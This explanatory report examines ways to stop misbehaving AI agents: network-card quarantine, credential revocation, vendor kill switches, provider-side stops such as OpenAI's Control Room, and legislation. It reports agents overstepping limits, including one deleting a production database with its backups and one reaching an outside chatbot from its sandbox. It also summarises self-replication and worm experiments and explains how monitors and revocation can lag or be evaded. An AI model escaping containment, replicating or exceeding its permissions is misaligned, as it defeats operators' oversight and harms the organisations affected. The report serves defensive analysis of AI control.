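Nvidia's main figures for this hardware are quarantine in milliseconds, up to 20 percent more agent capacity, and policy enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes the first two to the company. None of the three measures how often Sentry catches a misbehaving agent.

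In both launch announcements, Nvidia said that if an agent "attempts to move outside its software boundary", Sentry quarantines it in milliseconds. Nvidia didn't specify how many milliseconds, the type of violation, the number of agents on the machine or how busy the card was. The claim is plausible when the agent contacts a forbidden address, because the card already has the data and only needs to discard it. It's less plausible for a violation that shows up only in the next memory scan or when a classifier analyzes a long conversation. In those cases, the claim probably doesn't include the time Sentry needs to detect the violation.

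The 20 percent figure refers to efficiency, but Nvidia's October announcement gave no test conditions for it and did not define "agent capacity". The gain probably comes from running security software on the card instead of the host's processor, which leaves room for more agents. A Vera processor has 88 cores, the units that carry out its work. If security software had been using about 15 of them, moving it to the card would increase the cores available to agents from 73 to 88, a gain of about 20 percent. If so, the figure assumes a host that was already doing similar monitoring in software, and an operator who had no such monitoring would gain no capacity from adding Sentry.

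The figure of 800 gigabits per second predates Sentry. NVIDIA gave it as the top speed for enforcing rules on network and file access when it launched a BlueField-4 storage product on May 31. That day it also gave the same figure for the card's networking in general (NVIDIA, 2026). In its June technical description, NVIDIA repeated the figure without giving test conditions.

The card's maximum data rate is a poor guide to how fast Sentry can read requests. Dedicated hardware can quickly discard traffic from a listed address, but decrypting a request, evaluating rules about its content and running a classifier on it takes much more computation. The software company Tetrate tested Envoy, the proxy underneath Tower, on the previous card, BlueField-3. Tetrate moved encryption to special-purpose circuits, but all the rules about request content still ran on the card's 16 general-purpose cores.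 BlueField-4 has a more powerful processor, but an operator still needs to know how many requests it can decrypt and check each second.

Agents are unlikely to fill the connection. A very long prompt of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is roughly half a megabyte of text, and an 800-gigabit-per-second link could carry about 200,000 such prompts every second.

Nvidia also says that its DOCA security tools detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches". "Agentless" security scanners work without installing a program on each machine. Nvidia doesn't name the scanner it used for comparison, and some agentless scanners run only periodically. If that scanner ran once a day, 1,000 times faster would mean about once every 86 seconds, which would be a big improvement but still much slower than milliseconds.

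Some of the other figures in the October launch material concern the Vera processor, not Sentry. Nvidia reports that its partner CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured sandboxes starting more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor. Agents completed their loops 1.8 times as fast. A single rack supported more than 11,000 agent environments at once, which suggests that each card may have many agents to watch. The test with challenger agents that Biometric Update reported was of OpenShell, not Sentry.

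### What customers can get today

Nvidia announced the system twice under different names. On September 28, 2026, it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which consists of OpenShell and a "reference system design", a plan that other companies can use to build their own products. The design includes Sentry, which was optional and, as Help Net Security noted, required supported hardware. On October 21, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia presented the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which combines the same software with Vera Rubin systems in data centres and with smaller machines, such as DGX Spark, for agents that run locally.

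Nvidia said in October that the architecture was "now available". The same announcement ended with a legal notice that many of the products and features in it "remain in various stages" and would come "on a when-and-if-available basis". Technology companies often include notices like this, but Nvidia did not specify which features it meant, so a buyer would need to ask.

Many of the parts are available separately. OpenShell is free, and developers can extend it to run on processors from other companies, including Intel. NVIDIA offers Argus as a package that customers can install on their DPUs, and sells support for running DOCA in production. The older edition of Argus worked on BlueField-2 and later cards, so a company that already has one of these cards may be able to use memory monitoring without buying new hardware.

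Vera Rubin systems, which have BlueField-4 built in, were going into full production at the end of May. Their manufacturers include Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. Companies that want the whole arrangement will probably buy it from one of these manufacturers or rent it from a cloud provider. Nvidia says it is working with several cloud providers, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle, to offer infrastructure ready for OpenShell.

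Nvidia said in September that more than 100 organisations were working with the platform's technologies, but some are more committed than others. ServiceNow has put on general sale an agent called Arc, which uses OpenShell to enforce its rules. Security companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are adding support for the architecture to their products, and the Spanish banks BBVA and Santander are working with Nvidia to "explore" it. Most of the specific integrations Nvidia described involve OpenShell, and fewer involve Sentry.

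Anthropic's integration shows that the effect of a cut-off can depend on where the card sits. In its Claude Managed Agents service, the agent's loop runs on one server and its work happens in sandboxes on another. A customer can put OpenShell and a BlueField card around those sandboxes. The card could then control the agent's actions, such as commands and connections to company systems, but requests to the model start from the other server. If the card cut off the sandbox, the agent could no longer act there, but the model could continue to produce instructions.

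Newspapers quickly called Sentry a "kill switch". Despite its headline, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* more accurately described the system as a hardware-backed safety net, not a universal off switch. Sentry can act only on agents whose traffic goes through a card that the operator has installed and configured.

### Huang's case for engineering

Nvidia launched the platform during an argument about whether AI development should slow down. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier in September, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others in the industry gave similar warnings, which Huang dismissed as fearmongering. But he accepts that agents need better controls. At the launch, he said that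 "Safety and security require full-stack engineering", meaning work on every layer from the software to the chips. According to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026), he believes that engineering and stronger infrastructure can reduce many of the safety problems with agents.

Nvidia's engineers support this view with a comparison to the early web. In the 1990s, visiting a web page could mean letting a stranger's code run on your computer. Browsers made the web safer by isolating each page in a sandbox rather than relying on developers' promises to behave well. A malicious page could no longer easily infect the rest of the machine, and online business grew with that protection in place. The engineers conclude that the industry should work with the AI companies to speed up its work on safety.

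Containment is useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand why an agent misbehaves. A block on an unapproved address works the same way whether the agent misread its instructions, followed an attacker's or pursued its own aim, as long as the block holds.

But an agent is harder to sandbox than a web page. A browser can deny a page access to almost everything on the computer, because most pages don't need it. A company gives an agent access to its files and accounts so that it can use them, and the more useful the agent is, the less access the company can deny it. Browser sandboxes have also needed constant repair as attackers found ways out, and the people worried about the pace of AI development expect agents to get much better at finding them.

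Nvidia also has a financial interest in the conclusion. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, remarks that few companies are more invested in the success of AI agents. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, while more monitoring would increase it. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at Circular Technology quoted by Bomey, points out that running security models alongside working agents "creates another inference workload that did not previously exist". Hardwareluxx observed that in the full architecture, Nvidia would sell both the processors that run the agents and the ones that monitor them.

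This interest matters more for some parts of the argument than others, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The principle that controls should be outside the agent doesn't favour Nvidia much, because OpenShell is open source, works on other companies' processors and now belongs to an independent foundation, and rival firms can build similar sandboxes. But the claim that the controls need to extend into the network card supports buying a product that Nvidia sells. An operator therefore has good reason to want someone other than Nvidia to test Sentry, especially on a host that the agent has already taken over.

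## The case for stopping agents through accounts, security software and model providers

Sentry can do nothing about an agent on an ordinary laptop, or on a rented server without a BlueField card. But that agent still needs a service to accept its credentials before it can delete a customer's record or create a bill, and it needs a model, usually a hosted one, to supply its next step. People who hold the second view therefore argue that whoever controls the credentials or the model can stop the agent, whatever hardware it runs on.

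On this view, an agent is a new kind of user, and companies have been locking out users for decades. Microsoft has argued that a company's security system should treat agents as identities, according to CX Today. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert told IT Brew that a company building its agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, could manage each agent's identity and permissions with Amazon's existing controls. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security wants companies to control their own agents and treat everyone else's like any other intruder.

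The approach needs little new equipment, which is an advantage over Nvidia's. How well it works depends on how quickly a service receives notice that an agent has lost its access.

### Why a cancelled credential can keep working

Suppose the invoice agent now runs on an ordinary server without OpenShell. The harness logs in once with an identity provider, a service that manages logins for a whole company, and gets back an access token. It sends this token, instead of a password, with each request to the accounting service. The token lists who holds it, what the holder may do and when it expires, and has a digital signature that an outsider can't forge.

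The accounting service can check that signature by itself, so requests are fast and work can continue if the identity provider has an outage. But the check doesn't show whether the operator has since canceled the agent's access. If the agent gets a one-hour token at 2:00 and the operator disables the agent at 2:05, the token still works for another 55 minutes. At ten requests a minute, the agent could make 550 more requests in that time.

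Okta, a large identity provider, documents this behaviour in its own kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. The delay therefore includes the time someone takes to notice the alert and work through the steps.

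Operators can shorten the wait by issuing tokens that last only five minutes, but this requires many more logins. Alternatively, the accounting service could check every request with the identity provider. Revocation would then take effect immediately, but every request would be slower and an outage at the identity provider would stop all work.

Continuous access evaluation is a compromise between these. The identity provider notifies services when something important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account, and the services then reject the affected tokens. Microsoft offers this in Entra, its identity service, and says the notice can take up to 15 minutes to spread. It also lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one, since expiry is no longer the main safeguard. If the accounting service doesn't support continuous access evaluation, the operator has to wait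 for the token to expire.

Cloud companies can cut off access to their own services more easily, because they run both the system that grants access and the services that check it. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* covers access that a customer gives to an outside supplier for a limited time. This access expires automatically, but an administrator or the person who requested it can end it early in an emergency.

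An agent may also have access that continues after the token is cancelled. NHIMG's *How should organisations respond when privileged agent access must be revoked quickly?* warns about delegated permissions, stored sessions and plugin credentials. In the invoice case, the agent might have connected a reporting tool to the accounting service, and that tool would have its own token. The operator has to find and revoke this access too.

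ServiceNow's AI Passport, which promises to cut agents off "within seconds", offers a way around the token problem, because OpenShell and Sentry can stop the agent's requests before they leave. The accounting service might still accept the token, but it never receives the request. This works only if the agent runs behind OpenShell or a BlueField card, so this form of revocation loses the advantage of working on any hardware.

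ServiceNow also sells a tool that, according to CX Today, automatically replaces keys, removes accounts and revokes permissions across office computers, industrial systems and medical equipment. This is faster than having an administrator work through a list, but a system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will still accept the token until it expires.

Revoking an agent's access can be too slow even if it takes only a few seconds. Fortune (2026), in an article about ServiceNow's controls, described an agent that gained elevated permissions and deleted a company's entire production database, including every backup, in nine seconds. No attacker was involved, and nobody could have noticed the deletion and revoked the agent's access in time. If the agent had lacked permission to delete backups, the company would still have had something to restore.

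The people who favour identity controls mostly accept this, which is why they emphasise narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. When a credential expires, the agent loses the access it gave without anyone having to step in. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular told IT Brew the point was that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry works well for an agent that someone started for a project and forgot about, but it helps less when an agent goes wrong ten minutes after logging in, before its credential expires.

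### Kill switches from security companies

Security companies already have software on many of the machines where agents run, and several now sell a way to stop agents with it. On November 3, 2026, CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch for customers of Falcon, its security program for laptops and servers. When an administrator triggers it, the software is meant to stop the running agent, prevent it from starting again on that machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company's network. It also records each action.

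CrowdStrike's reasons for working on the endpoint are also reasons not to rely on a network card. A device on the network can watch an agent's traffic but can't stop a command running on the host. If the agent uses an open-weight model on the same machine, CrowdStrike (2026) argues, network-only tools "go blind". Checks built into the harness aren't enough either, because they inspect the prompt but not the model's response, and they can't catch every action.

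These are fair points, but CrowdStrike's kill switch doesn't yet do everything they describe. It stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central relay for a company's AI traffic, where the software inspects prompts and responses. Blocking an agent there has much the same limits as blocking it at a network card, so a script that is already deleting local files keeps running. DQ Channels describes endpoint termination as the next step.

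Once endpoint termination arrives, it should be able to kill that script, which Sentry can't do. But it will share the weakness of all security software that runs on the host. Software with this much power over a machine can also fail badly by accident. In July 2024 a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

JetStream Security's kill switch, released in July 2026, revokes an agent's permissions instead of stopping its processes. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream keeps a "blueprint" that maps what each agent may access and who is responsible for it. The switch can cut off one agent while the others keep running, and it can be reversed. Reversibility probably matters a good deal, because people who aren't sure anything is wrong will hesitate less to use the switch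 if a mistake interrupts one agent for ten minutes than if it brings down the company's systems.

Other companies, including Straiker and Trust3 AI, sell similar products, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Straiker's switch can suspend an agent or take away its tools and data. Trust3 AI's switch can also act by itself when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. CrowdStrike and JetStream leave the decision to a person, who has to know which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga considers that the hard part, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

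CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said of companies building agents that "they never had the off button, and now they do", though JetStream's customers might dispute that. He also called safe agents "a massive market opportunity for CrowdStrike", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, so CrowdStrike has as clear an interest in arguing for security software as Nvidia has in arguing for hardware controls.

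Many organisations have not tested a way to stop their agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a July 2026 report by the software company Kiteworks, which surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. It found that 79 percent of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had expected. Some of them have probably bought a kill switch since. But Khan found the stop controls in agent frameworks unreliable, so an organisation that has never tested its switch knows little about what it will do.

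### OpenAI's 35-second stop

A model provider can stop an agent without installing anything on the operator's machines. OpenAI has built such a system for its own research, but not for its customers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on November 9, 2026, describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

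*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an agent test, Control Room gives it an ID. The job sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, each time it needs model output. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, that engine and any other the job tries reject its requests for any model.

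The 35-second delay comes from caching. Checking every request afresh would overload the service, so the system briefly stores recent approvals, which can remain valid after the stop order. Access tokens cause the same problem, but with a delay of an hour instead of seconds. OpenAI can keep the delay short because it runs both the engines and the service that authorises them, and it is trying to reduce it to zero.

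OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research teams write their own job code and change it often. Nvidia gives much the same reason for keeping hard rules out of the harness. There are far fewer kinds of inference engine than of job code, and every agent has to use an engine. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that someone has started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

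If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. An agent that disabled it would therefore cut itself off, along with everyone else's research. At launch, this applied to all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's own program may keep running after the stop. The same is true of any cut in the path to the model. OpenAI doesn't treat the switch as a replacement for containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes and virtual machines, and says the company learned from the Hugging Face break-in in July not to rely on sandboxing alone.

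The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to decide whether to stop an agent. In September an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot from its sandbox. Diario TI reports that a monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person was looking into it three minutes after that. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. The staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room might have fixed the failed automatic stop, but it wouldn't have resolved the staff's confusion.

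A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule that staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Half an hour is about 50 times as long as Control Room takes, so a faster switch makes little difference while people make the decision. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it wanted its monitoring systems to shut down serious cases automatically. Control Room now accepts stop orders directly from those systems.

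None of this gives a customer a 35-second guarantee. OpenAI says its systems for serving customers are more centralised and that it can already take down a deployed model quickly, but Diario TI points out that the company doesn't say how quickly. Taking down a model would also stop every customer's agents that use it. To stop only one, the provider would normally cancel the key or suspend the account.

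The provider is also badly placed to decide when a customer's agent has gone wrong. A request to delete 10,000 records could be a disaster or the cleanup the customer asked for, and the operator is much more likely to know which. IT Brew asks who gets to use the kill switch when a company buys software with a built-in AI model, the vendor or the company's own head of IT. Either should probably be able to stop an agent, with the provider stepping in mainly when the agent is attacking someone else and its operator can't or won't act.

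### What has happened when agents lost their model

Malware is a useful test of provider control because its operator won't cooperate. Some malicious programs now request code or commands from a hosted model while they run. Antivirus software has trouble recognising them because the harmful code doesn't exist until the model generates it. But these programs have to contain their prompts and an API key for the model, and researchers can search for both.

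SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search for files containing model providers' keys. The security company's researchers wrote rules to match the keys' distinctive formats and ran them across VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. The year-long search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files weren't malware but harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, though some were linked to real attacks. The article also notes that malware containing a provider's key is fragile because it stops getting answers if the provider revokes the key.

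In November 2025, Google reported finding a similar program called PromptFlux. This experimental malware prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google said it had disabled the assets connected with the activity.

So providers can disable this kind of malware by cancelling its key, on machines that neither they nor the victims' security staff control. This is good evidence for the second view, but only for cases where the attacker built in a key that anyone could find. An attacker can pack dozens of keys into one program, or have it fetch a new one when the old one stops working. If the key was stolen from a legitimate customer, cancelling it will also break that customer's software.

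The largest test so far of a provider's ability to cut off access came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models under the Commerce Department's order. The withdrawal had nothing to do with misbehaving agents, but it was a strong demonstration of how far a provider's control reaches. For 19 days, customers could not have brought the models back by changing any setting on their own hardware.

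It was imprecise, since an order about foreign nationals also cut off American customers. Singling out a dangerous agent should be easier, because its requests carry a key tied to a particular account. But the same account may run hundreds of other agents, and unless each has its own key, the provider may have to cut off all of them.

An agent set up to call one of the two withdrawn models would have received errors until someone switched it to another. Anthropic's other models were still available, so many customers could move to a weaker model and keep working. Customers who had built a process around the withdrawn models' abilities had no easy replacement. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies would suffer most from a shutdown because they are more likely to depend on the same few models and have less money to spend on alternatives.

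A provider will hesitate to use the switch on uncertain evidence because, as with shutting off a data centre, doing so would harm other customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a switch triggered too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm.

### What lawmakers would require

The American bills mostly leave the technical choice open and focus on ensuring that a switch exists. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's withdrawal in June shows why the bill is right to demand finer control, down to a single account.

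The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling the agents themselves. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative behind the bill, complained that agents were loose in American networks and that nobody could see them or verify who built them. His complaint is close to the argument for giving every agent an identity. The bill wouldn't stop any agent by itself, but a common standard could help with the delays described above, because revocation works quickly only when services agree on how to share revocation notices.

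Two bills are called the "AI Emergency Button Act." The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them on September 16, and Tom Kean Jr., a Republican representative, introduced the other in the House on September 24. ITPro expected that it could take months for any such bill to reach the president's signature. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts in September to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, among other measures.

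Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already contains a different kind of stop requirement. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. The company that makes such a system must design it so that a person can use a stop button or something similar to bring it to a halt in a safe state. Requiring a safe state addresses Perez's objection that an abrupt stop can itself do harm, whereas a simple duty to cut off the model would not.

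In its July launch announcement, JetStream prematurely claimed that the Act "now requires" this. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, and the European Commission had already proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit. The requirement also depends on a system's purpose, not on how much damage it could do. An agent that enters invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it has the password to the company's entire accounts.

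Although no switch would cover every risk, Guccione sees a benefit in legal requirements because companies could rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' assurances. In the meantime, ITPro's experts advise companies to prepare for a shutdown by listing the processes that depend on each model, not relying on a single provider and having an alternative ready. This is good advice for keeping a business running, but it also means that when a provider cuts off a dangerous agent, the harness may treat the refusal as an ordinary outage and send the next request to a different model.

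## The case that no single switch can reach agents spread over many systems

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model in an agent to an actor in a play, and the harness to the stage and script. If the actor drops out, an understudy can take over. Nguyen told USA Today that a harness cut off from OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and then to a Chinese model. To stop the agent for good, someone has to shut down the harness. But Nguyen says a harness is only about 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. He therefore thinks the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole internet.

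Jason Rebholz also compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and said, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

### Replacing the model

A new model can take over easily because a harness like Codex sends it the whole conversation with every request. A basic loop of 30 lines is enough to carry on a task, though commercial harnesses are much longer.

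The harness needs a key for the second provider and a way to reach it. The invoice agent has neither, because its policy allows only one model at one provider, so Nguyen's chain of substitutions would fail at the first step. A company that has followed the usual advice about outages is more exposed, since its harness may already hold keys for three providers. The company would need to make sure that an order to stop an agent also turns off automatic switching to another model.

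Nguyen goes further and argues that a model without a harness has no personality, so it can't be rogue. That seems too strong, because models with different training can respond differently to the same text. If the first model had an unusual tendency to delete files, its replacement might finish the job properly. If the trouble came from an instruction that an attacker planted in an email, the new model will read that instruction too, because it is still in the conversation. The new model might refuse to follow it, but the operator can't rely on that.

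### One task in four places

Suppose a furniture company wants an agent to update its prices. The main agent runs on an employee's laptop and divides up the work. A sub-agent in one cloud reads supplier invoices and adds new prices to a shared list. Another, in a second cloud, copies prices from the list into the company's online shop. A partner company that sells the same furniture uses its own agent to collect the list and update its website.

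The main agent has misplaced a decimal point in its instructions, so every new price is a tenth of what it should be. At 3:00 the security team notices and quarantines the laptop.

| Where | What is left after the quarantine | Who owns it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | A harness with no connection to its model, and the record of the task | The company | The security team |
| First cloud | A sub-agent still reading invoices, and the shared list | The company, on rented machines | The company's cloud administrator, or the cloud provider |
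| Second cloud | A sub-agent still changing prices in the shop | The team that runs the shop, which has its own account | That team, or the cloud provider |
| Partner | The partner's agent, and the prices it has already collected | The partner | The partner's staff |

The sub-agents carry on because each has its own harness, its own copy of the instructions and its own connection to a model. If the sub-agent in the second cloud changes five prices a minute and the security team takes an hour to reach the people who run the shop, that sub-agent will make another 300 mistakes. The security team can block the partner from collecting the list again, but it can't correct prices on the partner's website or stop an agent there.

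The quarantine would have stopped all the sub-agents at 3:00 if each had needed fresh approval from the laptop before every change. Companies often avoid this design for good reasons: it slows the work, and a flat laptop battery can halt everything.

Stopping all four agents doesn't correct the price list. If the company starts a new agent the next morning without fixing the list, that agent will put the wrong prices back in the shop. Lu warns that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can affect other agents after the original run has ended, and recommends checking anything that a restarted agent will reuse. Lu adds that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work if the records of who started what are incomplete. The furniture company might then have to halt every agent in both clouds because it can't tell which ones are using the bad list.

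Perez regards this division of control as the main legal problem with stopping agents. Anyone near an escalator can legally press its stop button, but nobody has that kind of authority over all four parts of the furniture company's task. Perez surveyed 40 sets of rules on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop.

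Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. The incidents cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show that agents avoided being stopped because they were spread over many systems. Where a stop had been possible, the reason it didn't happen varied by type of incident. For economic and informational harms, it was mostly a lack of legal authority or of an institution to use it. For agents, it was mostly a lack of technical means, which suggests that better switches would help even before the law changes.

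### When there is no provider to ask

If all its agents use hosted models, the furniture company can also ask the model providers to suspend the accounts. But if the sub-agent in the second cloud uses an open-weight model running on the same machine, it has no key for a provider to cancel, and its requests to the model never cross a network card. Only someone who controls that machine can cut its power or network connection.

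The developer of an open-weight model can do very little after releasing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring that came with it. The developer also can't patch weaknesses in copies it doesn't host, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

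The problem is worst when the machine belongs to a victim. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It plans its next attack using an open-weight model that runs on the computers it has taken over. Model providers can usually refuse a harmful request or limit how many requests a customer makes, but Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" here. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) quotes their conclusion that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread".

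Hardware limits how agents can spread for now. The largest models need data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. The models that can run elsewhere are smaller and usually less capable.

### The odds of covering everything

A little arithmetic shows why completeness is so hard. Call a system "covered" if it has a working switch and someone with the authority to use it in time. Suppose an agent's work is spread over 20 systems, each with a 95 percent chance of being covered, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all 20 are covered is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

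0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A stop that works 95 percent of the time on each of 20 systems will miss at least one of them 64 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of covering all 20, it would need to work about 99.7 percent of the time on each. With 100 systems at 95 percent each, the chance of covering them all is about 0.6 percent.

Real failures are correlated because systems share software, settings and staff. Suppose the 20 systems fall into four groups of five, and each group has one administrator and one switch that covers either the whole group or none of it. The chance of covering everything rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. On average, one system in 20 still goes uncovered, but any failure now misses at least five systems, compared with an average of about one and a half when independent switches fail.

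When switches can fail from a shared cause, a complete stop is more likely than if they failed independently, but a failed stop leaves more agents running. If the only risk were a 5 percent chance that one software flaw would disable every switch, the operator would have a 95 percent chance of stopping every agent and a 5 percent chance of stopping none.

The agent's own behaviour can also create a correlation between where it runs and which systems are covered, and this one only makes things worse. The calculation assumes there is no such correlation. But an agent that keeps trying new systems will get blocked on the ones with good controls and end up on the ones without them. Average coverage is then a poor guide to coverage on the machines where the agent is running.

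The harm from missing one system depends on what the agent can do from there. For the furniture company, stopping 19 agents out of 20 would prevent most of the damage, but if the remaining agent can copy itself, the company may soon have 20 again.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided the ability to replicate into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing them on a new machine and staying there. The five models tested could do many of the component tasks, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat.

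AISI reported that success rates on 11 of these evaluations rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by the summer of 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent that can do each step on its own may well fail when it has to do them all in sequence.

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so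 they installed another developer's open-weight model.

Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. In one run, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without anyone intervening after the first instruction.

The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would probably have, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Each target also needed a powerful graphics chip. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have such a chip and are both reachable and vulnerable.

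Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly also argued that an attacker who sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy will almost certainly be noticed. Air and colleagues accept that the transfers are visible but point out that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time. Both points seem right for different networks, since a model arriving on an accounting department's server should set off an alarm, but one more model arriving in an AI company's data centre might not. Speed is also a problem, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically take days to detect an intruder.

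Guan and colleagues' worm spread further. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 week-long experiments in which the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines on an isolated network of 33. This network was deliberately vulnerable too, and the researchers made no attempt to hide the worm.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments from the newest results, which Anthropic published on October 12. In one, the researchers divided a small Google model among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. In the other, the researchers released a worm on a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached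 all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.

The model that ran on the TV boxes wasn't the one that spread. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same rate. Anthropic expected such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to eliminate.

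Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. These conditions seriously limit what the test shows about break-ins, but they matter less for household devices than for a bank, because many household devices have poor security. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that included more than 1.8 million Android machines in 2025.

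In all of these experiments, people told the agents to replicate. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, and that when models have tried to copy themselves elsewhere, something specific in the test has usually prompted it. This is reassuring about the risk of an ordinary company's agents replicating on their own, but a criminal could still tell agents to replicate.

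### What it would cost to shut down everything

Nguyen's last resort was to shut down the internet, but even that might not work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

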